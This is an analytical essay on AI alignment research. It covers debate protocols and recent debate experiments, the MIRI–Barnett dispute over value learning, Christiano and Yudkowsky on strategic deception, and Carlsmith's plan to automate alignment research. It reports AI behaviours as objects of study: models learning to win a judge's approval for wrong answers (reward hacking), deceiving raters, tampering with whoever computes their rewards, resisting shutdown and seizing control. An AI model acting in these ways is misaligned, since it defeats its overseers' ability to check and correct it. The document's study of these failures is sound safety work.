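This protocol fixes several weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. It works on each question instead of only on average. Bob has an explicit strategy, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's, which makes training harder.

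It doesn't extend debate to fragile arguments, since Li and colleagues cover exactly the same class of problems. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on this class if, like all the earlier theory, it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but has no structure anyone can exploit.

### Which version did the experiments test?

The results of debate experiments seem to conflict, partly because the experiments test different things. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' answers to reading-comprehension questions. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AI systems did help weaker judges when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. A debater can then help just by quoting the passage. When the judge can see everything, the benefit has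 been smaller and less consistent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, addressed another difficulty, that judges often have opinions before a debate begins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

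This is good evidence that a short debate can correct some false beliefs. But with only two answers to choose from, 57.6% isn't far above chance, and it is well below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

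Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate closer to code review, in which one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. They compared this with letting the solver defend its answer unopposed. Debate raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

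Removing the rebuttals made no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. The forum version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also shows how closely judges follow their critics. In one pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This supports using good critics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether honest arguments have an advantage over dishonest ones.

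These experiments used models that had already finished training, but the 2018 proposal was a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there through many more training steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

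In early runs, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, whether the answer was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues repaired this by limiting critics to 150 words, which restored the balance but also prevented them from explaining complicated objections. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

None of these three 2026 experiments had debaters split a claim into subclaims over many rounds, which is where obfuscated arguments arise. The judges saw a short exchange or a whole solution. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish their protocol from the theoretical ones. So neither the positive nor the negative results settle whether Barnes's objection is right. A safety team choosing a critic for code review can learn a lot from these experiments, but not whether debate will work on an argument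 too long to read.

Irving made a similar point in the 2025 discussion. He said experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that this was why so little practical work had examined it in detail. He wanted more trials with people and new sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a standard of very high reliability. An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow.

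### Telling a repair from a restriction

When a proposal changes after a counterexample, we can test the counterexample again under the new rules. For debate, we need to test both the dishonest argument and the honest argument it imitates, because a judge who rejected every argument would also reject the dishonest one. The change is a full repair if the dishonest argument now fails and the honest one still wins. If the dishonest argument fails only because the new rules exclude arguments of that kind, the change is a restriction, like Beta's decision to consider only polyhedra without dents.

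| Change | Dishonest argument | Honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | The liar must commit to details or risk a contradiction | Still wins |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent can find the mistake | Wins if the debaters can write it out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Earns almost nothing on average | Wins if it is stable |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Very likely to lose on each question | Wins if it is not too sensitive |

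Cross-examination is the clearest repair in the table. The other changes are partly repairs and partly restrictions, and a paper's title does not reliably indicate how much is repair and how much is restriction.

A restriction can still be an improvement. Researchers who combine the results of many studies often check whether dropping any one would change the conclusion, and a fuzzy argument that fails this check deserves little trust. It also matters whether users can tell when they have gone outside the restriction. The 2025 voting theorem did badly on this point because it required independent evidence, which the protocol couldn't check for. But under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can show that an argument is too sensitive before anyone relies on it.

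The honest but fragile arguments that Barnes wanted to rescue are still excluded. Because of Li and colleagues' lower bound, rearranging the same rounds and rewards again won't change this. A repair that includes these arguments would need to use some structure in people's judgements, or perhaps the debaters' own shortcuts for finding mistakes, as Barnes suggested.

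## Criticisms have versions too: the dispute over value learning

A criticism, like a proposal, can exist in several versions, and anyone who answers it has to pick one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have argued since the 2000s, in parables, talks and technical papers, that it is hard to give a machine human values. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 was evidence against part of their case. They replied that he had refuted a view they never held, and he answered that he had never attributed that view to them.

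### The Outcome Pump

The best-known early version is a parable in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. He also has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't take instructions in English, but it can scan the surroundings and match shapes, so he shows it a photo of his mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

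The pump has a regret button as a safeguard and steers away from any future in which he presses it. But a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button. If he forbids explosions, his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding exceptions, but he also cares about burns, shock, the family dog and much else, and he can't foresee which of these will matter. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

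The parable was part of a larger argument about AI. If human values are too complex to write down as a goal, any goal that programmers write will leave something out, and a powerful system pursuing that goal may sacrifice whatever they forgot. This is also a reason to have machines learn values, as in assistance games.

### Three claims about values

The dispute runs together three claims:

1. A capable AI will not understand human values.
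2. People cannot specify those values in a form they can point a machine at.
3. An AI that understands human values will not thereby act on them.

Understanding human values, the first problem, is different from caring about them, the third. A con artist may understand his victim's wishes perfectly and not care about them. The second problem is to get an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. An AI could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. People could also have the function without knowing how to make an AI pursue it. Many researchers call the second problem outer alignment and the third inner alignment.

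The first two claims also depend on timing. Martin Randall, a commenter on Barnett's post, says the view from 2007 was that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could certainly work out human values, but an unaligned one would kill everybody before they could use the answer. On this view, people needed a way to extract their values with tools that were still safe.

### Barnett's argument

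Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted that MIRI had never held the first claim and that GPT-4 didn't settle the third, but he disputed the second. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what people mean instead of what they literally say. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person. He thought MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than before.

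To show that MIRI had considered this part hard, he quoted several of its texts:

- In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares wrote: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."
- In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.
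- In the same talk, he said "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the system that maximises it.

In the comments, Barnett also cited Arbital's page on fully updated deference. It describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return the universe's true value. Having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", according to the page, but as of 2017 no formal proposal for one had survived criticism.

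Barnett expected MIRI to reply that a safe function would have to be much better than an ordinary person. He thought that reply would be inconsistent with the 2007 parable, where the judgements missing from the wish are the ones its user would make himself.

### The replies

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is different from, and much harder than, getting it into the AI's predictions. MIRI, he said, was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He compared GPT-4's success to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect that anyone can build it.

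Soares replied that his paper's abstract had warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. Barnett had already quoted a similar statement from *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at ..."*, where Soares wrote that he had "long said" most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at.

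Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, first denied that the organisation's case had depended on AI being bad at language. When Barnett explained the difference between understanding values and having a usable function, Bensinger thanked him for the clarification but said he didn't think MIRI had "ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem".

Barnett added a note to his post complaining that all three had read him as saying that MIRI expected AIs not to understand human values, a reading he had disowned in the post. He was largely right about their first replies, which answered an argument he hadn't made to the extent that they defended MIRI against the first claim. But the ball-bearings comparison is also a reply to his real argument, since it implies that progress on the second claim doesn't help much with the third. Lauro Langosco, another commenter, thought Barnett's actual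 claim was so close to the one he disowned that readers could hardly be blamed for confusing them, and admitted that he had done so himself at first.

The size of the update also depends on what else has to go right. Suppose alignment needs both a good value function and a way to make an AI pursue it. If GPT-4 raises the chance of the first from 50% to 90%, and the chance of the second is 1%, the chance of success rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. Barnett could say that the chance of success has nearly doubled, while Yudkowsky could say that almost nothing has changed.

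### Is it enough to have a short description of the goal?

One commenter restated Barnett's case as the claim that the goal no longer has to contain thousands of details, because a programmer can write a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. Another commenter objected that code for dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers would also be short, and nobody thinks that helps with alignment.

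This is a good objection, because people could always ask one another what was good. If the second claim had said only that we lacked a judge as good as an ordinary human, it would already have been false in 2007. Barnett also needs to show that a model's judgements are fast enough, and take little enough compute, to use throughout training. He later made this point explicitly, stressing that the function was "cheaply computable". Such a function is a real advance, though RLHF's reward models were already a rougher form of it.

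But the same use brings back the old objection to RLHF. John Wentworth argued in the comments on Barnett's post that people's answers to moral questions are not the same as their values. A system that searches hard for outcomes that people would call good may find some that only look good, like the hovering robot hand. Barnett accepted that using a human-level function on a superintelligence might have strange results, and hoped that millions of well-aligned AIs of roughly human ability would help solve that problem.

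A third commenter argued that an AI's better understanding makes every goal shorter to describe, including the bad ones. Suppose it takes 10,010 bits to describe human values and 10,000 to describe the raters' approval, and that each extra bit makes training half as likely to produce a goal. Approval is then about a thousand times more likely. If the AI learns more about the world and the figures fall to 110 and 100, the ratio is the same. No one knows whether real training favours short goals in this way. If it does, the important quantity is the difference between the two lengths, which GPT-4's answers to ethical questions don't measure.

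### The note of May 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his 2007 post, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He said the story was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, not literally about an AI. Algorithmic complexity here means the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements.

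In a comment, Yudkowsky illustrated this by supposing that 13,333 bits of information have to get into a system's preferences. The post is consistent with this being as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. The difficulty of making an AI care is part of the larger argument.

This makes the post more modest than it seemed to many readers. In the original text, Yudkowsky mocks a project that tries to write safe wishes by listing exceptions, and calls it futile except as a warning. So he does make a claim about difficulty, at least for that approach. But the pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone, and he never says in the post that an intelligent machine would fail to understand the wish.

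Barnett replied under the post that he had never interpreted MIRI the way the note described, though he wasn't sure the note was about him. He asked why Yudkowsky would stress complexity unless it made human values harder to give to an AI. He argued that if people have a function that reliably rates outcomes, the AI only has to care about that function, and referring to it is simple.

By this point they were arguing about AI rather than about who had said what. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something in the world has to compute it and the AI could tamper with that, for example by drugging a person who gives the ratings. Barnett was more hopeful, because evaluating work is usually easier than doing it and people can use other software to help them supervise.

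Another participant distinguished two ways complexity could support MIRI's conclusion. The first is that complex values are unlikely to arise in an AI by luck, and people don't know how to steer the process that forms its goals. The second is that complex values are harder to specify, so giving them to an AI takes more work. Barnett's short reference to a function answers only the second argument.

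The participant compared the first argument to breeding cow cells that will grow into meat in a vat. In the analogy, this requires about 500 genetic changes, and a new paper gives a formula for recognising the right genome. The breeder now has a short description of the target but still can't edit the cells. A critic replied that the analogy was fair when nobody had any idea how to direct an AI's goals, but that people now have several plausible plans, which MIRI's supporters should address.

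The first argument depends little on complexity. If a goal arose by pure chance, the odds against a particular 20-bit goal would already be about a million to one. Yudkowsky said that anything between a hundred and a billion bits is roughly the same problem. The second argument depends much more on complexity, and MIRI's side did make that argument. Arbital's page on complexity of value predicted difficulty because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

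### What the old texts support

There is good evidence that MIRI denied the first claim before GPT-4. Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" appeared in 2013. In a 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI warned that it isn't enough for a system to figure out the intended goals, because its designers must also build it to pursue them.

The texts support Barnett on the second claim. In his talk, Soares treated learning the right objective and connecting it to the system as two critical pieces of work, which is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered the first important. The agenda also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine.

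But the agenda went on to propose that machines learn values from data, much as they learn to recognise cats. GPT-4 learned its judgements in this way, so it doesn't contradict the claim that nobody can write them out by hand. Barnett agrees, and says the complexity of values mainly shows that an AI has to learn them. GPT-4 is evidence only against the broader claim that people would struggle to get a usable function by any method, and that evidence covers only ordinary cases at ordinary human quality. It still falls short of the ideal on Arbital, because it rates verbal descriptions, which can omit what went wrong.

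*The Value Learning Problem*, which Soares cited in his defence, exists in more than one version. The original, which MIRI (2015) announced on 29 January 2015, opened by warning that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Its abstract supports Barnett and doesn't contain the sentence Soares quoted in 2023, about a machine that understands its designers' intentions. That sentence comes from a later version of the abstract. If it was already in the 2016 paper that Barnett quotes, Soares had shifted the emphasis from specifying goals to acting on them about seven years before GPT-4, so GPT-4 can't have been the reason for the shift.

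Barnett's weakest quotation is from 2010. Someone had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Barnett takes this as a sign that Yudkowsky expected machines to master language very late. But the original remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other, so agreeing with it shows at most that Yudkowsky made a mistaken forecast, not that he thought language was what made alignment hard.

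However, sympathetic readers evidently understood the 2007 post as Barnett did. Yudkowsky objected that the distinction between outer and inner alignment was years younger than the post and that he had never accepted it as a clean division. But Rational Animations' video adaptation, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), came out on 27 September, eight days before Barnett's post, as the introduction to a series on outer alignment. Yudkowsky had approved the changes to his text, though he may not have approved the description of the series.

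### Retreat or clarification?

One commenter suspected "some motte and bailey" in MIRI's position. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced this comparison in 2005. A medieval motte-and-bailey castle had a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, which was hard to defend, and a cramped tower on a mound, the motte, which was easier. Someone who argues this way makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one they can defend when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has gone.

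According to the commenter, MIRI's modest claim was that extremely capable AI needs a value function much better than "pretty good". But MIRI illustrated it with a device that doesn't account for your wish to get your mother out of the building alive. Some readers took a bolder claim from the illustration and feared that ordinary requests would end in disaster.

A change of emphasis over 15 years can produce this impression without anyone being dishonest. In 2007 no machine could hold a conversation about burning buildings, so a writer didn't need to keep specifying which part of the problem such a machine would leave unsolved. Yudkowsky says he didn't expect GPT-4, so he didn't phrase his explanations to prevent people from misreading them after it appeared. Once machines could do one part, he naturally talked more about the others. A reader who remembers the illustrations thinks he has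 abandoned a position, while he remembers what he believed and thinks he is explaining it again. Barnett told him that he was responding to the post's text because nobody could know what its author had been thinking.

What an author emphasizes also depends on who is asking. In 2021 Rohin Shah described one line of reasoning as Yudkowsky's main argument in a draft summary. Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling anything his main argument unless he had called it that himself, because he had tailored his answers to Richard Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things to someone else. His request is reasonable, but it makes it harder for a critic to know when the whole case has failed.

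Dated statements are the best evidence of whether a critic has retreated from a claim or clarified it. They show that MIRI did not invent the third claim after GPT-4, but they don't support the suggestion that MIRI had never cared much about the second. Yudkowsky's guarantee about what he would have answered in 2007 and Wentworth's estimate that the MIRI of 2016 would have endorsed his summary as readily as the MIRI of 2023 may both be right, but they are less useful because nobody can check them.

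Predictions would help more, and the dispute produced a few. Barnett asked for an example of a moral judgement that people could make but models would still be unable to make by 2028. Soares thought the request missed his point, but proposed a different test. He suggested training a model only on writing from before about 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it invents an indirect approach, such as working out what people would want if they knew more. He didn't expect the next models to pass. He also said the test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about, so neither side would have to concede much whatever the result.

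Someone replying to Yudkowsky proposed a more direct test by asking whether his theory would be in trouble if a model that matched a very able person at long computer-based tasks carried out instructions as intended and let people shut it down. Even this test needs careful wording. If models stop resisting shutdown once they have exact instructions, as in the experiments Thorstad describes, one side could count that as obedience, while the other could ask why the instructions had to be so exact.

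A third sign is whether people admit what has changed. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early, and that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. These admissions make it more likely that most of the change was clarification, though his claim about what MIRI "ever considered" important still looks like a retreat. If MIRI's writers now used the parable to suggest that AI will take requests too literally, the motte-and-bailey charge would be much stronger. Yudkowsky's note makes the parable harder to use that way, because readers now see the disclaimer before the story.

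Barnett's criticism changed too. A year later, he called his wording careless and restated one of his main ideas in what he considered clearer terms. He wrote that around 2015, many people on LessWrong, the forum where the dispute took place, expected an AI to follow its assigned goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what users mean. This claim is about a whole community and about behaviour, while the original was about MIRI and a value function, so answering one doesn't answer the other. Barnett said the two were not identical, so readers can tell which one he is defending.

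A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, addresses the third claim directly. It compares AI motives with image classifiers, which make mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. An AI with somewhat alien motives might likewise be safe enough, even outside the situations it was trained on. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it calls relying on such motives in smarter-than-human AI "extremely dangerous" and recommends that anyone forced to try it with early systems move quickly to something better.

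## The strongest version and the version that will be used

Barnett and MIRI were arguing about what MIRI's old texts had claimed, so they had to go back to those texts. Someone deciding whether to fund research on value learning and someone predicting what an AI company will do next year have different questions, so they need to look at different versions of the proposal.

### Three purposes

- Checking a published claim. The target is the text as its authors wrote it, on the date they published it. A later correction doesn't make the earlier text true, and readers' improvements don't count in its favour.
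- Judging whether a line of research can succeed. The target is the best version anyone could build, including versions nobody has written down yet. One failed experiment is weak evidence here, unless the failure would survive repairs.
- Predicting what will happen. The target is the version that developers will run, with the budget, deadline and staff they have. It may be much worse than the best version they know about.

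The verdict on prover-estimator debate, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published it in 2025, depends on the purpose of the critique. The main theorem contained an error, so a critic would have been right to reject the paper as written. The research survived the error, because the revised paper has a corrected theorem and Li and colleagues later covered the same arguments with a simpler protocol. But neither fact helps much in predicting what developers will get from debate. When Kenton and colleagues used debate in training, they got a small but lasting gain in accuracy. People who say that debate failed, is promising, or helps a little may all be right, if they are answering different questions.

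People often use a verdict reached for one purpose to answer a different question. A company whose new chatbot flatters users can't excuse this by pointing out that RLHF could have given users' approval less weight, and a critic can't use that chatbot to show that RLHF is a dead end.

The best version of a proposal is an especially poor guide to what will happen when there are many developers and a single careless one could do serious harm. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of using the best version, the chance that all ten use it is about 35%.

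Christiano tries to get developers to use the best version of a proposal by requiring that a safe method also be competitive. If he found such a method, developers would have little commercial reason to run something worse, though some might still do so because they were in a hurry or didn't believe in the danger.

### Is severe misalignment a strange failure?

In his 2021 post on this search, Christiano wrote that he didn't want his AI to deceive him strategically and resist his attempts to correct it. He called this "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and felt that people should be able to avoid it whatever turned out to be true about neural networks.

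Yudkowsky called this a bizarre way to describe something that both of them considered the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that a reader new to the field, such as somebody at DeepMind, might conclude that a giant model trained to please human raters would be safe, on the assumption that a strange failure must need some strange extra code. He suspected that Christiano took for granted "exotic doing-stuff-right technology that does not exist". He said nobody could describe a safe method concretely enough for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to write a skeleton of the program.

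Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but newly finished bridges almost always stay up because engineers don't choose designs at random. The commenter cited Ben Garfinkel's similar criticism of the classic arguments for AI risk. Those arguments show that most possible AI systems with large-scale goals would behave badly, but not that people are likely to build one that does. The commenter also thought alignment would be harder than bridge-building for specific technical reasons, and wanted the case for danger to rest on those.

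Somebody answered that the comparison works only if at least one person can sketch a bridge that would stand, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI.

Christiano compared the failure to badly insecure software. He said that insecurity is in some sense the default, but that if he wrote some code and it was looking for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think he had made an avoidable mistake. A third commenter found this trivial, since the same is true of someone who straps rockets to an armchair, hoping to hover up to their roof, and dies in a fireball. Christiano replied that he was only claiming that the failure seemed preventable by some means other than not running the AI.

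Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the failure with different things. Christiano called it strange compared with what careful designers ought to be able to achieve, while Yudkowsky called it normal compared with the methods somebody could have coded in 2021. Yudkowsky's comparison is better for predicting what will happen, because developers can't run a method that nobody has invented. "Strange" is also a misleading word for a forecaster because Christiano himself estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. Whether to look for such a method depends on whether one exists, and the lack of one in 2021 is weak evidence about that.

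Yudkowsky's point doesn't show that every method people can write down will end in disaster. Christiano thought that an AI trained on human feedback would probably learn to deceive its raters eventually, but that this was far from certain and might take a long time. Forecasters need estimates like this, which the words "strange" and "default" don't provide.

### Five standards for being satisfied

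One commenter tried to place Christiano's method on a scale of how hard a proposer has to look for failures before being satisfied:

1. Naive: the proposer can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case: the proposer has tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case: the proposer has tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
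4. Ordinary paranoia: the proposer can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: the proposer also has a step-by-step argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter put Christiano at the third grade and guessed that MIRI wanted the fifth. They expected many AI labs to settle for the first grade, and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to reach the second.

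The scale explains how a critic can refute one person's claim about a scheme without refuting another's. Suppose everybody agrees that a scheme can fail in only one way, which has a 5% chance of happening. The scheme passes the typical-case standard but fails the worst-case one. Christiano would keep working on it, while a lab that only wanted success to be more likely than failure could accept the criticism and still release the system. A 5% chance is far too high if the failure would be catastrophic, but then the critic has to argue against the lab's standard rather than describe another failure.

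Christiano saw little difference between the third and fourth grades, since failure stories vary in plausibility and he saw no need to draw a firm line. He regarded the fifth as a later stage of the same work. Once he had been unable to think of a failure story for some time, he would try to explain why there couldn't be one.

Even the fifth grade wouldn't settle how a real system behaves. Another commenter asked Christiano why he wasn't more pessimistic, given that experts' security proofs in cryptography have gone wrong. He answered that security proofs usually leave a lot out. For almost any practical system described as provably secure, he expected that someone like him, with theoretical training but no special expertise, could quickly describe possible attacks that the proof doesn't cover. So before using an alignment method where failure would be catastrophic, he would also want people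 to test the system on inputs designed to make it fail, and to change the training in ways that seem as bad as possible while the argument for safety still applies.

### Vague problems and vague solutions

In 2022, in the discussion under Soares's survey, Christiano wrote that researchers should identify the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and work on those, even if they vaguely sense that others will turn up later. He didn't yet see the sharp left turn as a difficulty of this kind. Wentworth summarised this ("uncharitably", in his word) as assuming that describing the problem concretely and faithfully isn't itself the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already describe will fail automatically.

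Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that people can discuss examples of the difficulty, show why it defeats particular approaches, and say where it would appear if someone divided the problem into parts. They should also change their minds if it doesn't appear there. He didn't mean "formal". He would have accepted the sharp left turn as a name for what many failed approaches had in common, if people had first examined those approaches and seen them fail. Wentworth largely accepted this.

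A reader then suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems and found Soares and Yudkowsky vague about them, while they wanted concrete solutions and found him vague about those. Christiano disagreed. The Alignment Research Center was writing down specific algorithms for ELK and looking for cases where they did the wrong thing, and he described the output as code meant to solve major difficulties in alignment. He thought they actually disagreed about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable.

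His description of his own work seems fair, since the ELK counterexamples were specific enough to sort nearly 200 contest entries. But Yudkowsky had been asking for a plan for a safe AI, which an algorithm for one part of the problem does not yet provide.

Criticisms can be vague as well. Shah told Christiano in 2021 that his main worry, which he could raise against any algorithm, was that nobody can fully control which patterns of thought a model learns or how they will behave in new circumstances. Christiano said that this was only the start of a failure story. He would then ask what kind of model the training had produced, why it did well in training, whether some other model would have done better or been easier to learn, and why this one would then kill people. Sometimes the answers contradict one another, and the story no longer makes sense.

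But a story about a neural network has billions of details, so Christiano adds only a limited number before accepting it as plausible. Shah didn't think he could apply the method himself, because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's sense of when to stop.

### May a critic ask for code?

Yudkowsky's test was whether an ordinary engineer could write a skeleton of the program. Whether that is a reasonable demand depends on what the proposer is asking for.

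If a company says it has a method for keeping a very capable system safe and wants to build the system on that basis, critics can reasonably ask for the code. Someone at the company will have to write it anyway, and an engineer will have to fill any gap in the plan under pressure. The same demand is unreasonable if a researcher is asking for a year's salary to look for a method. "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) offered no working method, but it was still useful because it defined the property and showed what was wrong with the candidates. Instead of asking for code, a critic can ask what the researcher would count as progress and what result would persuade them to give up.

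Passing the test is also weak evidence of safety. Christiano's algorithm based on human feedback is easy to turn into a program, and he rejected it almost at once. Precise plans are easier to refute, so critics who target only those give other proposers a reason to stay vague. It would be fairer to count vagueness as a fault in proportion to how much the proposer wants people to risk on the plan.

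### Leaving the details to future systems

By this standard, one of the most important current proposals is deliberately incomplete. Its supporters want AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, including working out how to align systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can write the code for the final method, because the AI systems are meant to find it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for this in a 2025 essay. He starts with a milestone that Jan Leike had called a minimum viable product for alignment, which Carlsmith defines as AI that safely does every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building a safe superintelligence. So if people could build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the AI researchers first and have their help,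 and that help might let them succeed even if they couldn't do it alone.

The argument gives a good reason to prefer the best version of this plan to the best version of a plan that uses only human labour. It doesn't show that a developer in a hurry would get the AI researchers right, or would give them enough time to work before moving on to a more powerful system.

Carlsmith spends much of the essay on how people would tell good research from bad. He sorts research by how people check it:

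- Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text.
- Normal science relies on experiments and mathematics. People have a good record of judging it, though the judgements are less clear-cut.
- Conceptual research is work that neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to check, so people have to judge it mainly by thinking about it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because people could test its predictions.

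He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. AI systems could then do a huge amount of experimental work on ways of checking and supervising AI, which would help people automate the conceptual kind safely. For example, if people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they could train a system at level 1 and test whether it still works well at level 2. Success would be some evidence that it would also work at level 3.

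A commenter pointed out a difficulty with this example. A system that has learned to produce good alignment research and one that has learned to produce research that looks good to people will both do well at levels 1 and 2. Their research will differ in quality at level 3, where nobody can check it. The human simulator posed the same problem in the ELK contest.

Another commenter thought that the distinction between normal and conceptual science obscured a problem. Published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers differ by a factor of about ten, and repeating the experiments gives the same two answers. According to the commenter, one group had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, and more data wouldn't reveal this to people who never questioned the assumption. Carlsmith replied that scientists can probably test the explanation once a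 person or an AI suggests it. The commenter objected that people can check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but have no such check on a claim that nothing is missing.

The weakness raised in that reply is real, and it is a bad one for alignment research to have. But biology and AI capabilities research have it too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because companies will want to solve the problem for commercial reasons.

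One commenter imagined an owner who gives an AI $100,000 and promises it a reward once the owner can withdraw $1 billion and has spent a year checking for crimes and tricks. The owner could run a very profitable business without learning to judge any research. The example assumes that the AI can't seize the reward. That is hard to believe of a system that can earn $1 billion on its own, but the same point holds for a smaller business.

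### What to criticise before anyone has chosen a method

A counterexample to one training method can't refute this plan, because its supporters can choose another. A critic can instead challenge the assumptions that every version depends on.

One claim is that there will be a period when AI systems can do alignment research but can't yet take control. Carlsmith expects that any system able to take control could also do research at the level of the best experts, so systems that can do such research would probably exist for at least a while before any could take control. A commenter doubted this, suggesting that a million fast-thinking Stalins would be better at seizing power than at studying alignment. Carlsmith accepted that there might be such a gap between the two abilities, but he didn't consider it the central case.

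Another assumption is that people can tell which results to rely on. Even without knowing the method, a critic can work out how good the checking has to be. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 pieces of research, 50 of them contain a serious hidden mistake, and reviewers catch 40 of the 50. About 1% of the remaining results are bad. But if the design of the next system depends on 50 of these results, picked at random, the chance that all 50 are sound is a little under 60%. If people pick the 50 most impressive results instead, and some are impressive because of their mistakes, the chance is even lower.

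The plan also needs enough time. One commenter warned that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and that no amount of work on automating alignment could remove this risk. Revenue and chip production show whether capabilities research is working, and people can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and some of its failures may be permanent. Carlsmith largely agreed that this was very possible. He thinks that holding back capabilities development is extremely important even if people manage to automate alignment research.

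It is also easy to switch between versions of an unfinished plan in the middle of an argument. One commenter worried about an "unintentional shell game" over which work happens before the AI researchers are ready and which work they do afterwards. If a critic says that nobody could trust the AI researchers, a supporter can answer that people will still review their work. If the critic then says that human reviewers are too slow, the supporter can answer that the research is automated.

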